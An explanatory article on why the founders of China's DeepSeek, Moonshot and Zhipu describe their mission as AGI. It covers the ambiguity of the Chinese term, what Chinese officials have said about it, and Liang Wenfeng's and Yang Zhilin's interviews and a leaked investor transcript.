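# Why the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu say their mission is AGI

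## The companies, their leaders and the Chinese word for AGI

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI are Chinese companies that build large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng leads DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin leads Moonshot, and Tang Jie and Zhang Peng lead Zhipu. All four have said publicly that their companies exist to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. OpenAI, the American company that made ChatGPT, has the same stated purpose. The claim is more unusual in China because officials there talk mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and many executives follow them.

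### Three companies

Zhipu is the oldest of the three companies. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who trained in data mining (finding hidden patterns in large data sets), spun it out of his laboratory in 2019, a year after the government allowed researchers at state universities and institutes to start companies. Part of the early money came from a data-analytics platform that Tang already ran, whose clients included Google and IBM, according to an August 2026 profile of the three founders in the Greek newspaper To Vima. By mid-2025 he had raised about $1.25 billion from Chinese technology groups, the venture capitalist Neil Shen and state-backed funds. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, took the company public in Hong Kong in January 2026 in a $558 million offering. According to TIME's *Zhang Peng* (2026), it was the first of China's "AI tigers", the press's name for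 the leading model start-ups, to list. The company now calls itself Z.ai in English. People familiar with its operations told To Vima that its annual recurring revenue had reached $1 billion by July 2026.

Yang Zhilin was Tang's student at Tsinghua, where he enrolled in 2011 to study thermodynamics before switching to computer science and joining Tang's laboratory. He then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, with internships at Meta's and Google's AI research groups. Caixin Global, a Chinese business outlet, credits him with more than 20 papers, the best known being Transformer-XL and XLNet, two language-model designs from 2019. His first company, Recurrent AI, raised nearly $100 million. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, he and his colleague Zhang Yutao left it to found Moonshot. Five of Recurrent AI's investors filed for arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that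 the two men began raising money for the new firm before they had the waivers they needed. In 2024, Tencent, Alibaba, the investment firm Monolith and the social network Xiaohongshu together invested over $1.3 billion in Moonshot. Its chatbot and models are called Kimi. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the company publishes them so that anyone can run or modify the model, a practice known as open weights. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $8 billion to $50 billion in roughly six months of 2026, and the company is preparing its own Hong Kong listing.

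Liang Wenfeng studied in Hangzhou, started out in computer vision about two decades ago, and then built a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that used AI to analyse financial markets. He spun DeepSeek out of the fund in 2023. High-Flyer paid for everything at first, and in the spring of 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote that DeepSeek still had no outside investment. That left its value to guesswork, and Forbes guessed somewhere between $1 billion and $10 billion. In January 2025 the company released a cheap and powerful open model, and American technology stocks briefly fell. By May 2026 investors at a meeting were asking Liang how much money he could make by giving his methods away. DeepSeek's recurring revenue is about half of Zhipu's, according to To Vima's figures.

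These men know one another's work, and some of them know each other. Yang wrote machine-learning algorithms with Tang. Tang spoke with Liang in 2023, the year DeepSeek began, and later told his staff that Liang's "different ways of thinking" had impressed him. Engineers at Moonshot and DeepSeek have since built on each other's techniques. So the three companies are not independent cases of the same mission, and an explanation that fits one founder may fit another only because the two talked.

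### One phrase, two meanings

When English speakers argue about what AGI is, they disagree over how capable the system must be. ChinaTalk's working definition is a system that surpasses human performance in essentially all relevant cognitive domains. Others require only that it match people, or that it do most economically valuable work.

The standard Chinese translation of AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is also ambiguous. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means "in general use" or "universal", and is the ordinary word for things that serve many purposes. The phrase can therefore mean a machine with a mind as general as a person's, or AI that handles many kinds of task rather than just one, such as recognising faces. ChatGPT fit the second description when it was released. Heide writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is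 Growing* that translators choose between "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence" depending on context.

Both senses are common in print. China Electronics News (2024), a trade paper, said that AI had already entered the *tongyong rengong zhineng* stage, with large models as its representative. Global Times editors, introducing a discussion by Li, Li and Zhang titled *通用AI元年已过,落地应用如何破局* (roughly, "Year one of general AI is over: how can applications break through?"), called 2023 the first year of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. These two sources use the weak sense, in which the technology already exists. *大模型及其发展趋势* ("Large models and their development trends"), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, uses the strong sense. It credits ChatGPT with opening a way towards *tongyong rengong zhineng* but puts the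 "true" kind ten or even twenty years off.

The phrase also predates the chatbot boom. In September 2020, Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision scientist who had returned from Los Angeles, founded a Beijing institute with *tongyong rengong zhineng* in its name, according to his biography in the World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026).

### What officials have meant by it

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Heide notes that its drafters rarely mentioned general systems. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the leaders of that period as understanding AI through particular applications such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and industrial automation. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, concludes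 in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) that the Chinese phrase for AGI could safely be read as "general-purpose AI" in 2017. Little in the rest of the record contradicts this.

The harder case came in late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT, when the Politburo, the group of 24 senior officials near the top of the Communist Party, first put the phrase into the published summary of a meeting. Heide translates the key words as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence", followed by a call to guard against risks. The Chinese also supports the stronger translation in the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, which rendered the same words as an instruction to "pay attention to the development of AGI" and explained AGI as a more powerful version of current technology.

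Later commentary in the party press favours the weaker reading. In ChinaTalk's debate between a Believer and a Skeptic over whether China is racing to AGI, the Skeptic's strongest evidence is an opinion article published in the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, a couple of months after the meeting. The article cited the Politburo and contrasted "specialised" AI with the *tongyong* kind, which it described as systems that can do multiple tasks and are still in their early stages. The leadership commonly uses such articles to clarify new slogans, so this one is strong evidence. It isn't quite conclusive, because the state-run Economic Daily defined the same phrase as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which requires more than the ability to do multiple tasks.

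Spending and local policy are mostly consistent with the People's Daily. The industry ministry included *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing's city government followed the Politburo within weeks with two policy documents, largely about getting computing power and data to teams training large models. The documents also supported research on reasoning, AI agents, other routes to general systems, and aligning models with human intentions, so at least one of the drafters was thinking beyond chatbots.

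The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the state's guiding document to 2030, encourages work on several kinds of AI, including AI agents and embodied AI (AI in robots). It also calls for exploring development pathways for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*) to advance in parallel with models built for single industries. Because the plan gives general-purpose models their own sentence, Qian concludes that *tongyong rengong zhineng* must now mean AGI.

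Specialists still disagree. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford-hosted collection of expert responses to the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reads the line as "artificial general intelligence", while the writer Johanna Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI" and points out that the government's 2026 work report omits it. Qian seems to be right about the wording, since planners would hardly tell people to explore ways towards something that a trade paper had said two years earlier was already here. But the Chinese can mean ways of developing a field as well as ways of reaching a goal, so it could fit general-purpose AI too. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, and Costigan finds one line that comes near to AGI.

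The founders' remarks are easier to interpret because Chinese technologists often put the Latin letters "AGI" into Chinese sentences. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) clarifies the Chinese phrase in its abstract by adding the English term and its initials. A founder who uses the letters is using the English term, which hardly anyone applies to a merely versatile chatbot. But the letters have to appear in the Chinese original, because English versions of the founders' interviews routinely print "AGI", as the South China Morning Post did when reporting on the Politburo.

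When only a translation is available, the rest of the remark usually shows what the speaker meant by AGI. Tang wrote on his website that his mission was teaching machines to think like humans. Liang has called AGI a destination, and Zhang Peng has called it a marathon. These descriptions don't fit a technology whose first year was 2023.

### Where the missions might come from

One account traces the missions to Chinese research culture. Tang's laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory whose WuDao language models Yang worked on, were pursuing large general models before ChatGPT. On this account, the missions grew out of that work and would exist without OpenAI.

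Others think the Chinese founders imitated OpenAI, which showed with its GPT-3 model in 2020, and then with ChatGPT, that a company could attract money and talent by organising itself around AGI. On this view, the founders adopted OpenAI's goal along with its technique.

The remaining account of origins starts with mostly Western arguments that AI beyond human level could be catastrophic, so careful people must make it safe first. People who spread this warning also spread the idea that AGI would be the most decisive technology of all, and that idea may have reached China without the warning. This would be an "attention hazard", meaning harm done by drawing attention to an idea, even one that is already public.

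The founders may also have strategic reasons for talking about AGI. Qian lists commercial positioning and alignment with state rhetoric among the reasons Chinese AI figures do so, and such talk could help a company with investors, recruits or officials whatever its leaders privately believe.

### Reading the sources

There is less evidence for any of this than the number of articles suggests. Yang rarely gives interviews and has no public social-media account, according to Caixin Global. Most of the quotations that circulate in English come from a handful of long conversations in Chinese, so a line that appears in ten articles may come from a single interview. Translators differ over these conversations, as they do over the Politburo's wording. The English text is sometimes even further from the original. Caixin Global's summary of its own profile of Yang, for example, carries a notice that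 it was generated by AI and is for reference only. Such a summary is good enough for a date or a funding total, but not for the exact words someone used to state a belief.

The date and audience of a founder's remark matter as much as its wording. Shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, Zhang Peng told a Chinese podcast that he wouldn't have to think before choosing to achieve AGI over making a lot of profit. Qian grants that sceptics may dismiss Zhang's talk from that period as hype. It could equally be what he has always thought. A remark made before a company needed outside money is better evidence of what its founder believes than one made during a fundraising round. Such early remarks exist for DeepSeek, which High-Flyer funded for its first two years.

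Some of the most interesting material comes from private remarks. To Vima quotes a memo that Tang sent to employees in July 2026 and recounts what Liang told investors in May. Neither can be suspected of performing for the press in these remarks, but chief executives also have reason to motivate their staff and win investors' confidence. Outsiders see only the parts that somebody chose to pass on, and can seldom check them against a full text.

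## What Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said

Almost everything known about Liang Wenfeng's reasons for building AI comes from three long conversations. He gave interviews to Waves (暗涌), a Chinese business publication, in May 2023 and July 2024. In May 2026 he talked to investors for about four hours in a private online meeting, and a transcript leaked two months later. He named AGI as the goal each time, but his views on how to get there and whether it would make money changed a good deal.

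### A conjecture about language

In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) presented her conversation with Liang as his first public interview in more than a decade in business. His hedge fund had just named its new AI lab DeepSeek and said it would work on truly human-level AI. Yu asked whether the lab would train a general model or one for a field such as finance. Liang answered, "We're going to do AGI" (translated by Cosmia Nebula). He said language models were probably a necessary step and already showed some early traits of AGI, so DeepSeek would start with them and add vision later.

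Liang also had a theoretical reason for starting with language. DeepSeek wanted to test the conjecture that the essence of human intelligence may be language, and that a person who seems to be thinking is really weaving sentences in their head. If so, a machine that handles language well enough is already thinking, and a human-like AGI could emerge from a language model. Liang did not claim to know whether the conjecture was right, and he told Yu that finding out was what excited him most about the project. This was the closest he came in 2023 to defining AGI, and he described a mind like ours without listing jobs it must be able to do.

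Liang said his motive was curiosity. He said DeepSeek would do "research and exploration" and leave applications to others. He also cited curiosity to explain why High-Flyer had bought thousands of AI chips before ChatGPT existed. Asked about the commercial case, he said he probably couldn't find one, because basic research has a very low return on investment.

High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek, but Liang was also seeking outside money when he made his 2023 remarks. He told Yu that he was talking to other possible funders, and that many venture capitalists hesitated because they eventually needed to sell their stakes and wanted products soon. The remarks were a poor sales pitch, since the research-first plan he described was what put these investors off.

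One line in the English version seems to contradict the rest. Liang says that High-Flyer has no KPIs (key performance indicators, or numerical targets for staff) and no so-called "missions". He was explaining how the fund assessed its salespeople, and added that it didn't work out sales figures and commissions from the start. The original Chinese word was probably *renwu* (任务), which can mean a mission but is also the everyday word for an assigned task, such as a sales quota. When he talked about his company's purpose in 2026, he used a different word, *yuanjing* (愿景), or "vision".

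### Originality against imitation

Yu interviewed Liang again in July 2024, two months after DeepSeek released V2, a model so cheap to use that it set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. Nebula translates him as saying "our goal is AGI". *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's annotated translation of the same interview, has "our destination is AGI", which is closer to the Chinese text from Waves, where Liang says *mudidi* (目的地), the end point of a journey. He also used the Latin letters "AGI", so he meant the term in its strong sense.

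Liang gave AGI as DeepSeek's goal when explaining why the company designed its own model architecture. Most Chinese companies at the time copied the design of Llama, Meta's open model, and built applications on it. Liang thought that was reasonable for a company whose goal was applications. DeepSeek wanted larger and stronger models than its computing power would allow with existing designs, so it had to invent more efficient ones. He estimated that the best Chinese work needed twice the computing power of the best foreign work because of weaker model structure and training methods, and that less efficient use of data doubled the requirement again. DeepSeek's V2 model had cut the memory needed for attending to earlier text to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount. Liang described V2's low price as a side effect of that research.

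He told Yu that AGI could take "two, five, or ten years" but would come within our lifetimes. DeepSeek had no agreed roadmap, even internally, but had bet on three areas. The first was mathematics and code, a natural testing ground because, as in the board game Go, a system can check its own answers and so teach itself to a high level. The second was multimodality, the handling of images and other media as well as text, which might also be necessary, as might contact with the real human world. The third was natural language itself, in line with the 2023 conjecture.

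Besides curiosity, Liang now had another motive, which was for China to join a worldwide research effort as an equal. He thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, not the year or two that people often cited. For thirty years, he said, Chinese technology companies had waited at home for Moore's law to bring them better hardware every 18 months, and they were now treating the scaling law the same way, as though it fell from the sky, when generations of researchers in mostly Western technical communities had worked to make both happen. He thought China was now rich enough to contribute and blamed its failure to do so on a lack of confidence, since companies like Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had plenty of money. There is national feeling in this, but ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's own mission statement mentioned neither competition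 nor safety, only curiosity about the mystery of AGI.

### How far to trust the leaked transcript

A PDF presented as the full transcript of Liang's investor meeting began to circulate in China in late July 2026. The Chinese text opens with a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Momentum Works, which publishes a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated a selection of the questions and answers with a similar disclaimer. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, published a bilingual version taken from a Chinese technology outlet, and TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) used "reportedly" in its summary. These versions probably all come from one recording, so their agreement does little to confirm the transcript.

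There are better reasons to think that the document is genuine. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported on 18 June, five weeks before the leak, that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors in May. The transcript fits that date, because Liang mentions a model release at the end of April and expects another around the end of June. He also tells the investors that the company earns roughly six times its costs on the models it serves, which fits the 545 percent profit margin in an analysis DeepSeek published in February 2025. A careful forger could have matched these details, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, from August 2026, adds that the leak reportedly made Liang so furious that he paused a new funding round and put off plans for a stock-market listing, which would be an odd response to a fake. Shen Jihui (沈积慧,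 2026), in *梁文锋和哈萨比斯两个为AGI下注的人* ("Liang Wenfeng and Hassabis, two people who bet on AGI"), an article on the city news site of DeepSeek's home town, treated the AGI remarks as Liang's own without qualification, though Shen may have relied only on the same PDF.

The transcript is probably reliable on Liang's arguments but less so on his exact words. Speech-recognition software seems to have produced it, and some passages are garbled. In one, an investor asks about catching up with the "Office" and "MIS" levels in coding. Momentum Works explained "MIS" as DeepSeek's own training software, but DeepSeek can't catch up with its own software. The investor more likely said "Opus" and "Mythos", two models from the American company Anthropic. The host asked the investors not to pass on figures or share recordings, so Liang probably spoke more freely than he would have in an interview, though he was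 also raising money from them.

### The ladder to AGI

Liang told the investors that people needn't agree on a definition of AGI to aim for it. In the transcript, he conveys his own definition mostly through an example. He claimed that today's AI already outperforms people when it is given a full description of the problem and all the background, but that nobody can provide this in an ordinary office. An employee who has spent two months at a company knows who is meant by "ask Xiao Wang to come over". An AI system needs to be told who Wang is, what his job is, where to find him and what to watch out for when approaching him. It lacks continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after initial training. With that ability, Liang said, a model could spend two months settling in like anyone else and then do the employee's job.

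Liang pictured progress as a ladder with language models as the bottom rung. In 2025 the industry reached chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in 2026 it reached agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Each rung depends on the ones below, so no effort is wasted, but each also has a limit. By Liang's account, chain-of-thought took models past the best humans at olympiad mathematics and programming, then brought them no closer to AGI. He expects agents to reach a limit too, solving every problem they can without replacing an employee. The next rung is continual learning, followed by models that can develop their own successors, and then embodied intelligence, meaning robots that do housework and look after old people.

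Liang chose this order partly because he wanted each new stage to need as little extra work as possible, and a model that can do research could do most of the work on robots. He said that building robots first would be miserable labour and that he didn't want his staff to work overtime.

A transcription error may have distorted one exchange about this order. An investor asks why DeepSeek would solve continual learning before "general intelligence" (通用智能), and Liang replies that building general intelligence by hand is tiring, takes masses of data and labour, and gives poor value. Momentum Works translated it that way, but both speakers probably said "embodied intelligence" (具身智能). Liang had said almost the same thing about embodied intelligence in his opening talk, and the complaint makes much more sense there. He had also just said that a model with continual learning could do everything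 people can, so it would be strange for him to treat general intelligence as a separate, later project. Either way, Liang puts continual learning first.

Liang was most specific when an investor asked what he would want AGI to do first. He hoped it would help him build the next version of the model and, once AI had bodies, build the next version of the robot. This is a researcher's definition of AGI, because it singles out one kind of human work, making AI, and assumes that a system able to do that can do the rest.

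Liang applies the same thinking to the models DeepSeek builds now. He said they were meant mainly to be useful to DeepSeek itself, and only then to the public. A model that helps its developers lets them build the next one sooner, and that one helps them more. He called this the fastest way to AGI. He said AI still worked alongside people, not on its own, but that DeepSeek was now certain it needed AI's help to reach AGI. Specialists use the term recursive self-improvement for the strong form of this process, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each advance speeds up the next.

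Liang expects recursive self-improvement to be gradual, while many others who expect it also expect a sudden leap. When an investor asked whether AGI would arrive without any critical point, he agreed but added that progress would be non-linear. On this view, progress accelerates because each improvement speeds up the research behind the next one. Earlier in the talk he had called the self-improving stage a "singularity" (奇点), then taken the word back, saying that the change would be gradual and might take a long time. He expected robots to be the final stage, and said the natural endpoint for DeepSeek might be embodiment, because ordinary people need food, clothes and somewhere to live, and don't need a computer.

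Liang's only evidence for this sequence was the steps already completed, and the most important step, continual learning, is missing. He said nobody had found a method for it that worked, and that DeepSeek had promising ideas but had got none of them to work. He thought many techniques might solve the problem together, and likened the search to a lucky dip that anyone at the company could try, because the work needs ideas more than chips. He may well be right that continual learning is the obstacle, but he was confident about everything that would follow it, including the robots, without being able to say how anyone would achieve it.

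### What changed after 2024

Liang had no agreed roadmap to AGI in 2024, when he gave a range of dates for it. Two years later he had a roadmap but no longer gave dates. When someone at the meeting asked in the chat how long AGI would take, he answered that Chinese models might match foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026, but that this wouldn't be AGI, which would at least have to learn continually.

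Liang used to count multimodality as one of the three bets, but he now calls it a "component" (组件), on a level with web search. DeepSeek will build it into versions after V4, its main model at the time, because consumer products need it, but he no longer thinks it raises the upper limit of intelligence at this stage. He said DeepSeek won't do video generation, 3D or "world models", a loose term for systems that learn how an environment behaves. He conceded that video is a good business but said it isn't on the way to AGI.

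His explanation of China's lag has changed too. In 2024 he said the gap was between originality and imitation, and that more investment did not mean more innovation. In 2026 he told investors that practically every difference between the two countries, in talent, models and applications, could come down to computing power. He estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time and the Chinese ones only tens of billions. Training a model of the American size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's latest, and DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's older H series. The two accounts aren't entirely inconsistent, since he was already complaining in 2024 about American bans on chip exports. But he was then calling for Chinese engineers to be bolder, which would not fix a shortage of chips.

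Liang's statements have changed most on the subject of money. In 2023 he couldn't think of a commercial reason for this kind of research. In 2026 he had no doubt that AGI would have enormous commercial value. He said he always asks himself what would bring the greatest return at the moment, and that he would make products if he thought they were the answer. By this reasoning, AGI is now the best investment as well as the most interesting problem, and part of his commitment to it depends on that remaining true. He may have been choosing arguments that investors like to hear, and he may also have changed his mind as AI became a very big business over those three years.

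### Money, products and working time

DeepSeek's fundraising has mostly matched what Liang said about outside capital. In July 2024 he said the company had no short-term financing plans. It took its first outside money in 2026, in a round of just over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) that valued DeepSeek at about 367.5 billion yuan before the investment. According to Sinocism, Liang put in 20 billion himself, about 40 percent. Tencent invested 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital 3 billion each. The introduction that Sinocism translated overstates what Liang had promised when it says the round broke his principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". He had looked for funders in 2023, and in 2024 he told Yu that nothing would stop DeepSeek from making applications if it needed to.

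Liang told the investors he would use the money to buy chips and keep his staff. He said he would be delighted to spend all of it on chips within six months if enough were for sale. He called the stability of the team DeepSeek's one essential interest and said that if nobody left, the company was bound to achieve AGI sooner or later. The funding round had eased his biggest worry because it made employees' share options valuable.

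Liang said that DeepSeek had to think about survival because the government wouldn't give it a cent. But the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund had invested 1 billion yuan in the company in return for shares, so he may have meant only that the state gives DeepSeek no subsidies and would not rescue it. ChinaTalk interpreted the remark as reassurance to investors that the company would manage its finances soundly.

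Liang has put little effort into consumer products, as he said he would. When DeepSeek's chatbot became a sensation around the Lunar New Year of 2025, he did not spend heavily to keep its new users and compete with ByteDance. He told the investors that he saw those users as sesame seeds, worth picking up if they were close to hand, while the watermelon lay further on. He said that at one point DeepSeek didn't want to keep maintaining the service, but the users wouldn't leave. The company had no sales staff or customer support. He admitted that many of its products were unfinished and that it had not tried to finish them.

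Liang repeatedly called this "restraint" (克制), a word that *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) singles out as unusual for a technology founder. He applied it to prices as well. DeepSeek charges other companies enough for use of its models to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months. Liang believed he could double the price and nearly double his revenue, because customers would hardly use less. Instead he had cut one model's price to a quarter of what it was, and staff cheered in the company chat group. In 2024 he had described his profit as small, but earning six times one's costs is not a small profit. Someone at the meeting wrote in the chat that ten months was too good a return, and Liang agreed that there was room to go lower.

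Liang also argues that DeepSeek can publish its weights and still make money if it limits its prices. Anyone may run DeepSeek's models and sell access to them. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its own costs, a rival whose costs were twenty times higher could still undercut it. If DeepSeek charges six times its costs, that rival can't match the price and make a profit. So publishing the weights costs DeepSeek almost nothing as long as it keeps its markup modest. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on DeepSeek staying far more efficient than everyone else.

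The evidence on working time is weaker, because it comes from Liang alone. He told the investors that *zhengshi* (正事, roughly "proper business"), meaning work the company assigns, such as preparing V4 for release, should ideally take up no more than half of an employee's time. He said people spend the other half on whatever research they think important, with no targets, as long as the company has enough computing power. This agrees with what he told Yu in 2024, that DeepSeek was entirely bottom-up and staff could use its training chips without approval. Other remarks from the same investor meeting fit less well with this. About half of his core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing examples for a model to learn from, slow work that few people would choose to do in their self-directed time. He was also reorganising DeepSeek into departments, some with a strict hierarchy,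 because much of the work could no longer progress without them.

### Whether the mission pays

An investor asked Liang how he would balance AGI against the capital markets, since DeepSeek had started as pure research but now had outside shareholders and would one day have public ones. Liang said he could have both. He thought that revenue from business customers might reach several hundred million dollars in 2026 and that the company might soon make a profit. If the technology stopped improving altogether, he said, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its existing models, and that alone would support a listed company.

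Another investor asked whether DeepSeek might model itself on Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T. Liang said no, because DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, needed to earn money and might one day have to live off its business customers. But he also argued that many great companies had become better at business by pursuing something beyond profit. He said the goal of AGI attracts good researchers to DeepSeek and gets them to work together, and their models then bring in customers without much effort. As evidence, he cited 2025, when rivals fought hard for chatbot users and lost many of them to DeepSeek, which wasn't trying to win them.

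That is one success, and DeepSeek might have had it with the same model and no mission. Liang also has to show that the mission made the model possible by attracting and keeping the people who built it. He did say that fewer people leave DeepSeek than leave its competitors, but he also said that the share options had relieved his fear of losing staff. He reconciled these statements by arguing that if the longest-serving employees stay, the others will stay for less money because they want to work somewhere that can achieve AGI. Even if he is right, this means he doesn't rely on the mission to keep his most important people.

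ChinaTalk finds it hard to doubt Liang's conviction when he has invested so much of his own wealth, but the 20 billion yuan is weaker evidence than it looks. Jiang saw Liang's leading role in the round as a way to secure his control of the company, and Hindustan Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s wealth hits $55 billion after fresh funding* reported in September 2026 that his fortune had more than tripled since January. Somebody with no interest in AGI might have made the same investment. The income that DeepSeek turned down in 2025, before it had any outside money, is harder to explain without the mission. Liang would say he lost nothing, because the larger reward was always going to come later. But few other founders in his position would have taken that risk, and he had been describing the same priorities to Yu since 2023, when they were putting investors off.

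The pressure on those priorities is growing. Any delay from the leak was short, and by late September DeepSeek had reportedly raised about 100 billion yuan more at a valuation of around $86 billion. Liang's stake had fallen from 81.65 percent in June to 67.4 percent, and the company was preparing for a possible listing in 2027.

Liang doesn't seem to have spoken in public about AGI since the leak, but one of his engineers, Liu Shengyu, has. In September Liu wrote in a blog post that if Anthropic reached AGI first, it would be like Nazi Germany getting nuclear weapons before the Allies. According to NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb*, Liu didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI open and affordable enough. Liu treats AGI as a race that the wrong side could win. Liang had talked to his investors about catching up with America, but never in such terms. He had also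 told them that everyone at DeepSeek probably understood its vision a little differently.

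## What Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has said

Yang Zhilin offered investors both research and products when he raised nearly 2 billion yuan for Moonshot in 2023, while Liang Wenfeng, who was also looking for outside money that year, offered only research. Yang has named AGI as his aim ever since, but he has changed his mind about what to sell and what to give away while pursuing it.

Yang gave his fullest account in two interviews published in late February 2024, one with Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), a Chinese publication on technology start-ups, and the other with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News. Moonshot was a year old, had about 80 employees and was raising more than $1 billion, so potential investors were part of his audience. In the Chinese text of the Tencent interview he uses the Latin letters "AGI", so he cannot mean the weaker sense of the Chinese phrase.

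### A theory made of scaling laws

In the Overseas Unicorn interview, which ChinaTalk translated as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, Yang said that AI is "just a set of scaling laws". A scaling law describes how a model improves predictably as its computing power, data and size grow. Yang said it was the only thing that had worked in 70 or 80 years of research. The best models of the time took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and he was confident that Moonshot would reach the upper figure within a year. He also expected scaling to stop models from making things up, provided someone found the right data. When Zhang asked how likely the scaling law was to fail eventually, he put the chance at about zero.

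He divided the technology of AGI into layers. The bottom layer was scaling combined with next-token prediction, in which a model learns to guess the next fragment of text (a token). He said every company builds on this layer, and that OpenAI was ahead because it had invested in it for four or five years.

Yang placed two unsolved problems in the middle layer. The first was to represent anything in a single form, as a computer does with 0s and 1s. Existing models could handle a book or a video, but not a large 3D scene or everything on someone's hard drive. The second was the shortage of data. Yang compared a model to a black box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation would have to work with the data cable unplugged, learning from material it produced itself. The top layer was the abilities users notice, such as planning, following complicated instructions and working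 through long documents. Yang thought companies that solved the middle problems differently would end up with very different abilities at the top, and that this gave a newcomer a chance against OpenAI.

Long context belongs to the top layer in this scheme, but Yang also gave it a much bigger role. Context is the amount of text a model can consider at once. He described the history of language models as a series of increases in context, from about 5 words for the word2vec method, to several dozen for the networks of the 2010s, to several thousand for the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. By 2024 the figure was in the hundreds of thousands. He said every problem was really a long-context problem, and that with a context of a billion tokens today's problems would no longer be problems. A model with unlimited context could read raw bytes and pixels, so engineers wouldn't need to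 cut each kind of data into tokens first, which would bring models much closer to the single form of representation he wanted. It could also take in a user's whole history and adapt to that person without further training. He insisted that length was worthless without accuracy, which is why Moonshot advertised its long context as "lossless".

His account of the history is sound, but it only shows that better designs had longer contexts. A model with a billion-token context could still reason badly. Yang seems to have moved towards this view. In November 2024, when he presented the mathematics model k0-math, he told reporters that deeper reasoning was the most important ability for AI to develop and that it set the upper limit on what AI could do.

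Yang's idea of unplugging the data cable, so that models no longer depend on data from people, has lasted better. In February 2024 he predicted that by 2025 or 2026 models would do most of their computing on data they had generated, and that developers might spend ten times as much on running models to produce that data as on training with it. He said this was fairly easy for mathematics and code, where problems have clear limits, but that nobody had a complete solution for general problems. By November he had a method in mind, reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. People might label 100 examples, he said, and the AI would do the rest. Models would still need some data from people under this method, but much less.

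### What AGI would cost

Overseas Unicorn asked Yang how much money it would take to reach the AGI he had in mind. In ChinaTalk's translation, he answered tens of billions of dollars, though the figure also circulates in English as hundreds of billions. Yang's other figures support the lower number. He said that models had to grow by two or three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times) and that GPT-4 had cost several tens of millions of dollars to train, and a thousand times that is tens of billions.

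Yang didn't expect to raise all the money from investors. The business would have to earn enough at each stage to pay for the next, which is one reason he said that AGI and the product were both goals in themselves and neither was a means to the other. He also thought that user data would eventually improve a model more than increasing its size would, so a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. But both arguments treat the product as a means to AGI. He was more consistent when he told Zhang that applications were both a way to achieve AGI and the purpose of achieving it.

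When Overseas Unicorn asked whether an AI company should tell a story about AGI or a super-app, Yang first said that it depends on what investors are thinking, which was candid in the middle of a funding round. He then said he cared more about how the two goals relate than about the story. His theory of that relation is too detailed to be only a pitch.

Yang said that a few leading companies might dominate for five years, but that in 50 years AGI would be as ordinary a commodity as electricity. If he is right, large profits from AGI will be temporary.

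### "The only meaningful thing"

Chinese investors had cooled on large models in the middle of 2023, and in the Tencent interview Zhang asked whether Yang, like much of the industry, had moved from talking about AGI to talking about commercial uses. Yang said that of course he wanted to do AGI, that it was the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and that Moonshot was building applications too.

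His best-known line comes from the same conversation. Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) prints it in Chinese and English: AI, for him, was about how to change the world over the next ten to twenty years, and not about finding PMF in the next year or two. PMF is "product-market fit", the point at which a company has a product that enough people want. Zhang had just put to him the opinion of Zhu Xiaohu, an investor at GSR Ventures who backed only applications of AI. (GSR had also invested in Yang's first company, and was later among the investors who took him to arbitration.)

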